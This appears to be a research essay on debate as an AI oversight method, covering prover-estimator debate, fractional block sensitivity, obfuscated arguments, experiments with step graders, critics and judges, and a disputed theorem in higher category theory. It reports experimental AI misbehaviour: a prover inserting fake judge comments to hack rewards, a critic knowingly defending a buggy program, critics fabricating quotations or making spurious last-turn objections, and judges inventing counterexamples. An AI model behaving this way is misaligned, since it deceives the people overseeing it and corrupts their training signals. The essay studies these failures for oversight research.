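A true claim that rests on 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, shows why stability matters. A dishonest Bob can say that each step is 99.8% likely to be right, which lets him give the whole claim a probability of only 13.5% without contradicting himself. Whichever step Alice picks, his estimate is off by only 0.2 percentage points. The rules can't simply punish such small doubts, because an honest Bob who knew that one step was false, but not which one, would give each step 99.9%.

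The July 2026 version also reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who have since joined as authors, found and fixed it. The error was in the definition of stability, which was based only on small changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the answers to the subclaims before it. The corrected definition uses small changes in each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability.

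Suppose a claim needs two of three sources to be right, and all three are. Bob gives each source an 8% chance of being wrong. If he treats the errors as independent, the claim fails 1.8% of the time. But he could say there is a 12% chance that exactly two sources are wrong, with each pair equally likely. Each source still has an 8% chance of being wrong, yet the claim now fails 12% of the time. The earlier definition ignored this possibility because once one source is wrong, the chance that the next is wrong rises to 50%. It could therefore count an argument as stable even though a dishonest Bob could undermine it with correlated doubts.

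The correction looks incomplete, because the July version still uses conditional probabilities in both the formal definition and the rule for which of Bob's probabilities carries over to the next round. In the example with four subclaims, if the first three draws came out true, Bob would start the next round committed to 0% for a fourth subclaim that is true three times out of four. Alice could then profit by saying that 0% is too low. The calculation above assumes instead that Bob's overall probability of 75% carries over, in which case she can't profit. The exact figures in the theorem deserve some caution until this is resolved.

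### A reinforcement-learning test

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training finds the strategies that the theory predicts. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. In each debate, the prover defended one answer and broke its claim into subclaims, and the estimator, which could see the passage, gave a probability for each. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, who would have found such questions easy. Guan and Hou had the judge check each final subclaim several times and took the majority answer.

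The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. After every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the prover towards higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

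Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 0.6 without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had drifted from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, with rewards near zero. The largest version took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

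Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't automatically become something models can learn, and that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. The first conclusion is fair, but these results don't give the second much support. They themselves list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and a prover that adjusts only every fifth round gets about 20 adjustments in 100 rounds. Their abstract also describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed and usually lost.

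The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments either. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Their results are evidence that this training set-up doesn't work with small models, but they aren't evidence about whether a capable estimator could stop a capable prover from profiting from a hidden flaw.

### Fractional block sensitivity

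In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler way to use stability, which gives Bob an explicit strategy. In their example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept the claim if a majority of the papers in the field were correct and supported it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of catching a false subclaim. But if she says that 50 papers support it, a single mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be only 2%.

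Li and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which depends on Alice's answers to the subclaims and on the rule that combines them. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the result. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets these conditions is ρ.

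If all n steps of a proof must hold, each step is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is n. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In a large field where exactly two thirds of the papers support the claim, ρ is 4.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false subclaim |
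|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and it needs a majority | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and it needs a majority | 50 | 2% |
| The claim needs all of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The debate has four rules:

1. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't add up to the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit set in advance, she loses.
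3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves on to it.
4. After d rounds, a human judge says whether Alice's answer to the last subclaim is right.

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong. Reversing all her wrong answers to the subclaims would give the right answer. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, with a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in each later round, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

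If the limit on ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. If the debaters repeat the debate 293 times, the chance of missing the lie every time falls below 1%, since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. If each claim rests on 99 papers or other subclaims, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom of three levels, so repeating the debate takes 293 human judgements, while checking every bottom claim would take almost a million. A fourth level would lower the minimum chance of catching the lie in each run to 1/256 and require 1,177 runs.

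These numbers are for a judge who never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly faults a correct answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. The overseer would then have to estimate how often she loses, which is 1% of the time if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she isn't. Telling those rates apart with 99% confidence either way takes roughly 1,500 runs.

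Bob's task is much easier than in earlier debates. Li and colleagues point out that he doesn't have to know whether the subclaims are true, only how the result depends on them. He can also use the same strategy on every question, against any strategy Alice uses, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers and works only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. If ρ is at least 4 in every step of a three-level argument, anyone who wants to be right 99% of the time must ask for at least 63 judgements, even if they can see the whole tree of subclaims and have Bob's honest help. This is because with fewer questions, there is always some set of answers that could be wrong and would change the result if they were, but that the questions would probably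 miss.

Better rules would therefore have to use something besides answers to individual questions. Some results in interactive proof theory use the code of the program that produces the answers, but human judgement has no code we can read. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without a second debater. According to Li and colleagues, this method works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition again rules out fragile arguments, and human judgements are unlikely to meet the second.

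### True arguments that lose

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, she loses even if all 50 do, because a single flaw would overturn her argument and Bob would be unlikely to find it. Nobody needs to find a flaw or show that her conclusion is false for her to lose.

The same can happen in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their rules err on the side of safety, because the rules can't distinguish a true argument from a false one if small changes in the subclaims' probabilities make a large difference. The rules therefore reject some true claims in order to catch false ones, which gives up some completeness for soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this restriction is natural when people have to make imprecise judgements, and compare it to the way researchers who combine many studies leave out one at a time to see whether their conclusion depends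 on it.

An overseer who rejects an argument as fragile should give it no credit but has learned nothing new about its conclusion. Alice, the prover, can then try again, and she needs only one stable argument. If only a bare majority of 50 papers supports her claim, she might look for experimental evidence instead. Training should teach her to prefer stable arguments, as a good programmer learns to write code that is easy to test.

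Rejecting fragile arguments does the most harm when a true conclusion has no stable argument. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses every time if she gives the right answer with a fragile argument. If she gives the wrong answer and falsely says that two thirds of the papers support it, she may lose only 1 run in 64, which gives a 99% chance of at least one loss over 293 runs. On such questions, she has no reason to be honest. Li and colleagues guarantee that honesty is Alice's best strategy only on questions for which she can find a stable argument, so overseers should be especially careful with her answers to other questions.

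### Ordinary proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof fails if any step does, so it is as fragile as an argument can be. A proof with 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 and would lose at once with a limit of 4.

Alice could get around a limit on ρ by splitting the proof into two halves, then splitting each half again, and so on. Each split has a ρ of only 2, because both halves must be right. But after ten rounds, Bob's chance of catching an error is 1 in 1,024, no better than if he picked a step at random. The debaters would need 4,714 runs to catch a false proof with 99% probability, so checking all 1,024 steps would take less work. An overseer therefore has to limit the number of rounds as well as ρ.

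Adding a second proof doesn't help much either. Suppose Alice has two independent proofs of 500 steps, each enough to establish her conclusion. Accidental errors are much less likely to make the whole argument fail than in a single chain of 1,000 steps. But ρ falls only from 1,000 to 500, because a dishonest author could hide one error in each proof. Further proofs of the same length wouldn't lower it.

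Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest adding evidence for each step instead. If the judge's answer on every step has enough independent support, taking a majority vote at each step makes the whole argument stable. The mathematician John von Neumann used a similar method to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a human judge could tell.

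By Li and colleagues' measure, ρ, adding evidence for each step doesn't help at all if the errors can be coordinated. Suppose each of 1,000 steps depends on a majority of three pieces of evidence. A dishonest author can break the argument by corrupting two of the three pieces for a single step, and ρ rises to 1,500. Extra evidence protects much better against accidental errors than against errors an author places deliberately.

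For most ordinary proofs, the practical alternative is to write out and check every step, as in doubly-efficient debate. This does not help with the very long arguments that recursive debate was meant to handle.

### Barnes's objection

In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve her original examples of them. She also pointed out that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step.

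In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater claims that none of the 1,024 ranges contains a factor, and loses under the new rules. But the honest debater relies on the proof that the test for composite numbers works, and every step of that proof has to hold. If the proof is long, the same rules reject it too. Barnes had wanted a way to accept honest arguments like this one.

Irving replied that he agreed, and that he and his colleagues hoped to run more debates with human participants and build collections of questions that test for obfuscated arguments. He thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

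He qualified the stability condition when Barnes described it, adding that the prover must also know how to answer every subclaim correctly. Without that requirement, Alice could use an algebraic encoding to make almost any argument appear to have plenty of independent evidence, even though she might have no way of knowing the answers to the new subclaims.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked Barnes why the result shouldn't change people's minds, given that it confines the problem to true arguments that lose. How much that matters depends on how often a true conclusion has only fragile arguments, which nobody has measured. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from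 a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

Barnes would prefer rules that depend on what the debaters know as well as on the form of the argument. A judge could then accept the long proof about the test, because experts would have a good idea where to look for a mistake in it, and reject the argument about the ranges, even though a single error would invalidate either one. Nobody has found such rules yet.

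## Experiments with step graders, critics and judges

Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Most have tested how well people and AI models spot errors in short solutions to problems with known answers, which is a simpler task. They are still relevant to the overseer's problem, because an answer key can show that a solution is wrong without showing where the error is.

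### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Trainers who want a model to reason well can use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key. They can instead use a step reward, usually called a process reward, which depends on a grader's verdict on each step.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) gives an example in which a model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), but the two have opposite signs. This leads it to cos 28°, when the right answer is n = 152. An outcome reward gives no credit for any of the solution, including the correct subtraction, whereas a step reward gives credit for the subtraction and penalises the mistaken rule.

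Outcome rewards are easy to produce, but they reward reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Step rewards avoid this if the grader is good, but expert graders are expensive. Some developers therefore grade a step by having a model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested several graders trained on such labels. On hard problems, these graders did worse than general-purpose language models prompted to criticise each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports very low scores for a grader trained on automatic labels, and concludes that annotated steps still matter for finding the first error.

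### Wrong answers in which nobody found an error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve AI models. Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise looked for the earliest error in each. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions and answers. Three mathematicians examined each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers threw out about 30% of the solutions examined because no three mathematicians agreed.

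Sometimes the experts agreed that every step was correct, but the final answer didn't match the key. This is the problem the overseer faces, and the researchers discarded these solutions too. They report that such cases were rare (less than 1%) and came mostly from Olympiad-level problems. If that percentage is of all the solutions the experts examined, there were fewer than about 50.

ProcessBench discards solutions whose final answer is marked wrong but in which the experts found no error. Some of these solutions may contain an error that all the experts missed, and others may have been marked against a wrong answer key. Discarding them makes sense for a benchmark, which needs labels that everyone trusts, but it means that nobody can use ProcessBench to test how a grader handles such solutions.

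The 1% figure probably understates how often an ordinary overseer would face this situation. The experts had a correct solution to compare with, and knowing that an answer was wrong gave them a reason to keep looking. The solutions were also short, averaging between 5 and 9 steps. Even so, in the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions that stayed in the benchmark, compared with 80% of the sound ones. Some of the disagreements were presumably about which error came first.

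The opposite mismatch, a right answer with a flawed step, was much more common:

| Source of problems | Right answers with a flawed step | Flawed solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% | 34% |

The last column depends on the researchers' choice to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An overseer who starts at even odds and then learns that an Omni-MATH solution has a flawed step should still give its answer a 34% chance of being right. For a grade-school problem, the chance is 3%. In the simple model of step checks, half of flawed arguments were assumed to reach true conclusions, which looks too high for these problems. The solutions came from models available in 2024, and results may differ for stronger models.

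### A second model to check the criticisms

When a problem asks for a proof, there is often no final answer to compare with a key, so trainers have to grade the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to give each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal error. At first they rewarded the verifier for giving scores close to those mathematicians had given. But a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 earned the full reward even if the errors it described didn't exist.

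A verifier rewarded only for correct scores can invent errors to support them, so Shao and colleagues added a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score with invented errors earned little reward. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. The second model gave those ratings itself, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from mathematicians would be.

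The researchers later used both models to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier examines a proof several times.
2. The second model votes on each analysis that reports an error.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported error survives, the proof counts as correct.
5. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

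This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. It is a strict version of the rule that an overseer may reject an argument only after locating a flaw, since another checker must also confirm the flaw. The rule is easier to defend here than elsewhere because competition problems usually ask for proofs of true statements, so the only question is whether the proof deserves credit.

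However, a proof with a flaw that the verifier can't find gets labelled correct, and the verifier then learns from that label. For the hardest problems, the researchers kept refining proofs until one passed 64 checks or they reached a set number of rounds. If the verifier missed a flaw 90% of the time, 64 independent checks would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but extra checks wouldn't help with a flaw it always missed. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs and found complete solutions to 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so hidden flaws don't seem to have been a serious problem at that level.

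### Flaws that graders notice but don't explain

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by the research organisation Ought in 2020, tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Some of the arguments for false claims could be identified by their implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

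In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well language models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could criticise the bad ones. The results suggested that even large models can detect some flaws that they can't or don't describe. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

A model that rates an answer as doubtful without identifying what is wrong with it resembles an overseer with a global refutation, except that the model may be responding to a flaw that someone else could easily point out.

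### Judges who check and judges who repeat

In more recent experiments, a judge hears the critic's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a prover write programs or solve visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids. A critic said whether it agreed with the answer, and both then argued their positions before a weaker judge. For comparison, the prover also argued alone. The researchers could check the answers against hidden tests and correct grids, but the judge couldn't.

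The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, although one of them fell to 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

| Prover and critic; judge | Wrong answers accepted, without critic | With critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic | With critic |
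|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16.0% | 8.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.5% | 13.5% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.3% | 14.9% | 67% | 53% |

The acceptance figures are shares of all verdicts. The checking figures are shares of correct verdicts in which the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the last two pairings, judges checked less when a critic was present and more often just summarised what the critic had said. Claude Opus labelled this behaviour, and the researchers hadn't yet compared its labels with human ones.

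Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each matters. There is better evidence that the critic needs an advantage. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge in the first row with the 122B model, the gain from the critic fell from 14 points to 3, because the stronger judge caught more errors on its own. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made almost no difference in the three successful pairings.

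A June 2026 update makes it less clear whether judges are checking the critic's argument or repeating its verdict. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and found gains in five of eight pairings. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly how often it reached the right verdict, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but the researchers suspect that judges are often just endorsing the critic's verdict. The 98% checking rate for this judge covers only its correct verdicts, so it doesn't rule that out.

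Human judges may respond differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after they read a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a case for only one side didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

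### A test case that settles the matter

One of the programming debates shows how a judge who suspects a flaw can locate it. Given two numbers, n and s, the program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes added up to s, or print "No" if there wasn't one. A tree is a set of points in which every point except the root hangs from a parent, and a point's subtree is that point and everything below it.

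The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n points and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of at least 1. The prover's program, however, rejected totals as too small only if they were below n.

Without a debate, the judge traced the program on the three sample inputs and one trivial case. The program passed all four, so the judge accepted it.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the correct minimum in the debate, but the full transcript shows the critic defending the program as correct. It had listed n = 2, s = 2 as a test that the program passed. While preparing its speech, it noticed that the only tree with two points has a total of 3, so the program should have printed "No". It had been told to keep defending its position, so it decided to argue that the program was correct anyway. This private reasoning ended up in the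 transcript, and the judge mentioned the critic's doubt about that test in its verdict.

The judge then made up its own test, n = 3 and s = 3. The program accepted them and built a root with two children. The subtree sizes were 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, not 3. The judge followed the calculation from the start, found that the check for small totals was wrong, and rejected both the program and the critic's assessment. It didn't have to decide which debater was more credible. It was also lucky, because the critic had found a counterexample and was trying to explain it away.

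A good test case helps only if the judge runs it. In a debate between gpt-oss models, the critic correctly said that a program would fail when n = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Judges can also invent counterexamples. In another debate, the prover and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for writing to position −1 of a list, which the line just before that step prevents. The judge had been told to show a specific failing input if it believed there was a bug, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this instruction encouraged it to make one up. In all three debates, running the program would have settled the question.

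### What an objection is worth

The experiment also gives real figures for how often critics object to right and wrong answers. These follow from the counts that Elasky and colleagues report:

| Critic | Objected to wrong answers | Objected to right answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 78% | 1% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 49% | 3% | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 73% | 5% | 15 |
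| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 47% | 4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 63% | 16% | 4 |

In the simple model of step checks, the refutation was 90 times as likely to appear against a false conclusion as against a true one. None of these critics was that reliable, although the puzzle figures rest on only one or two mistaken objections each. An objection from the weakest critic should move a judge from even odds to about 80% confidence that the program is wrong. That justifies running a test, but in many settings it would be a poor reason to reject the program outright.

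Objections to correct answers were more common for programs than for puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a false account of how a program runs can easily convince a judge who doesn't run it, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples.

Tests can also be wrong. The researchers tried BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and flagged problems with the instructions or tests in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that is 10 dates, but the test required 9. Both debaters wrote programs that returned 10, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Every step of the argument was sound, and the test result that seemed to refute it was wrong.

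### Training critics to win

In these experiments, nobody trained the critics to win. Such training would reward them for looking harder for flaws, but also for exploiting the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model as both prover and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which didn't change during training, judged each solution by voting on it eight times. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

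The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Finding a flaw therefore doesn't settle the verdict, since a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, as ProcessBench shows. A judge who finds a mistake can no longer rely on the prover's answer and may have to solve the problem to check it. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than checking one step and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

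Even so, the critic raised the prover's peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key as the reward. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic. Without one, the prover's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. On tasks without an answer key, trainers wouldn't know when to stop before accuracy fell.

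Making the steps easier to check didn't solve the problem. When Kenton and colleagues used no critic and had the prover write its solution in short numbered steps, the prover's accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

The critic had to follow a word limit. In early experiments without one, its criticisms grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, add that the prover's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The critic still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations from the prover's solution.

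Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if the critic argues against a correct solution. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. Users get only the prover's first answer, so the critic matters only for its effect on training. But they do worry that a word limit will stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The limit would hinder the critic more with long arguments, where even describing the flaw may take more than 150 words.

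A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They trained models on easier mathematics problems, and the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It used emotive language to call solutions incomplete or inadequate, and judges increasingly rejected correct answers. In longer debates, it sometimes called a solution correct at first and then condemned it in its last turn, when the prover could no longer reply. The prover's accuracy still rose. Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the problems, which were so easy that the models and judge already did well on them. The rules may also matter, since this critic gained from every rejection, whether or not its objection was true.

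The two experiments suggest that rewarding a critic for every rejection can improve a prover while making the critic's statements less trustworthy. An overseer might accept this tradeoff if it uses the critic only for training, but it can't if it relies on the critic's objections to decide whether to accept a particular argument.

Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train critics directly. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. Like the models that Saunders and colleagues tested, the second critic could apparently recognise more errors than it could use in an argument, although a judge that was noisy or hard to persuade may also have slowed its improvement.

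It is not yet clear whether a critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and criticisms from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and choosing those that did best with a weaker judge. Choosing solutions for their appeal to the judge lowered accuracy on some tasks, and adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most effective criticisms had no measurable further benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, by contrast, a critic that never changed was no better than no critic.

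Picking the best of 20 samples puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run, in which the prover has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main tests. It turned off the critic's private reasoning, so the critic often listed several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. Letting critics think before they object should help.

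### Which experiments pose the overseer's problem

Most of these experiments include arguments with wrong conclusions, but few include a case where the judge knows the conclusion is wrong and nobody can find the flaw in the argument.

| Experiment | Who knew that the conclusion was false | Whether anyone found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded | The annotators, from the answer key | No |
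| Physics arguments by Barnes and Christiano | The debaters | Not by the debaters |
| Ought's arguments about film reviews | The researchers | Sometimes, by participants |
| Wrong programs in Elasky and colleagues' debates | The researchers, from hidden tests | Often, by the critic or judge |
| Wrong solutions in Kenton and colleagues' training | The researchers, from the answer key | Sometimes, by the critic |
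| Flawed proofs that Shao and colleagues graded | Nobody, since the statements were usually true | Usually, by mathematicians or the verifier |

Only the first two rows match the overseer's position, and they show only that particular people failed to find a flaw, not that nobody could. In the debates about programs and mathematics, the judge never saw the hidden tests or the answer key, so it didn't have to weigh a refutation against steps that had all checked. Neither those debates nor Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate included arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

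A direct test would give judges both an answer key and the results of step checks. Researchers could collect wrong solutions in which experts had found no error and mix them with correct solutions paired with false answer keys. A judge who always trusted the key would reject the correct solutions, and one who always trusted the step checks would accept the wrong ones. Researchers could vary the length of the solutions and the share of false keys to see whether judges changed their verdicts as much as they should. Finding enough wrong solutions that experts had passed would require longer or harder problems than those in ProcessBench.

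## Mathematical theorems refuted before the error was found

Published theorems have sometimes stood refuted for decades before anyone found the mistake in the proof.

### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

The closest case concerns the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's idea that algebra could describe the shape of any space, ignoring stretching and bending. The algebraic structure he had in mind, an ∞-groupoid, consists of points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on. Rules such as (ab)c = a(bc) hold exactly in a strict ∞-groupoid, but in a weak one the two sides only need to be connected by a further deformation, which makes the algebra much harder.

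Kapranov and Voevodsky's *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* (1991) claimed to prove that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every shape. Carlos Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (October 1998) proved that strict ∞-groupoids can't describe the surface of an ordinary sphere.

The heart of his argument is short. Let a and b be two deformations that start and end at the same motionless path, and let e be the deformation that does nothing. There are two ways to combine them, written a ∘ b (side by side) and a • b (one after the other). In a strict ∞-groupoid these obey an exchange rule:

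(a ∘ b) • (c ∘ d) = (a • c) ∘ (b • d)

Inserting e in two different places gives

a • b = (a ∘ e) • (e ∘ b) = (a • e) ∘ (e • b) = a ∘ b

a • b = (e ∘ a) • (b ∘ e) = (e • b) ∘ (a • e) = b ∘ a

Under the strict rules, a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly equal. In a real space, a and b can change places only by sliding around each other, either clockwise or anticlockwise. On a sphere, one of these moves cannot be deformed into the other. The strict rules do not distinguish these moves, so a strict ∞-groupoid always misses part of the sphere's shape.

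Simpson made very few assumptions about how the algebra is turned into a space, and Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed that their construction satisfied all of them. He concluded that if two of their propositions were true, their main result was false. But he didn't identify a faulty step. He suspected the problem came from elements like e, and guessed that their method might prove a weaker theorem in which such elements do nothing only up to deformation. He called this a conjecture because he hadn't checked it.

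### Why both sides seemed credible

In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

Voevodsky gave two reasons why the dispute lasted so long. Simpson couldn't show where Kapranov and Voevodsky had made a mistake, so it wasn't clear whether the error was in their paper or his. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by then. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but Voevodsky said nobody challenged them on it.

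Readers also had mathematical reasons to hesitate. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had published a similar negative result in 1981, but it covered only structures in which every path has an exact inverse. Kapranov and Voevodsky had pointed out that their structures needed inverses only up to deformation. Clemens Berger's later result allowed for this, but it covered only the standard way of turning the algebra into a space, and Kapranov and Voevodsky used another. A reader who had seen that neither result applied to their theorem might reasonably have expected the same of a third.

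But these results also made Simpson's more plausible, since they all supported the same conclusion and he had removed the restrictions that kept them from contradicting the theorem. His paper was detailed, while the 18 pages it contradicted left out much of the reasoning in a notoriously intricate subject. A reader who found no mistake in those pages had learned little, because many of the steps were missing. The refutation therefore deserved more weight than the proof, even in 1998.

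Nobody had found a flaw in either paper, so an overseer who rejected an argument only when someone had found a flaw in it would have accepted two theorems that contradict each other.

Opinions stayed divided. In 2005, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* summarised Simpson as concluding that one of the two papers must contain an error. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treated his result as proved. Yet in August 2013, *Homotopy Type Theory*, an Institute for Advanced Study news item about a programme Voevodsky had helped to organise there, still said that he and Kapranov had proved Grothendieck's conjecture.

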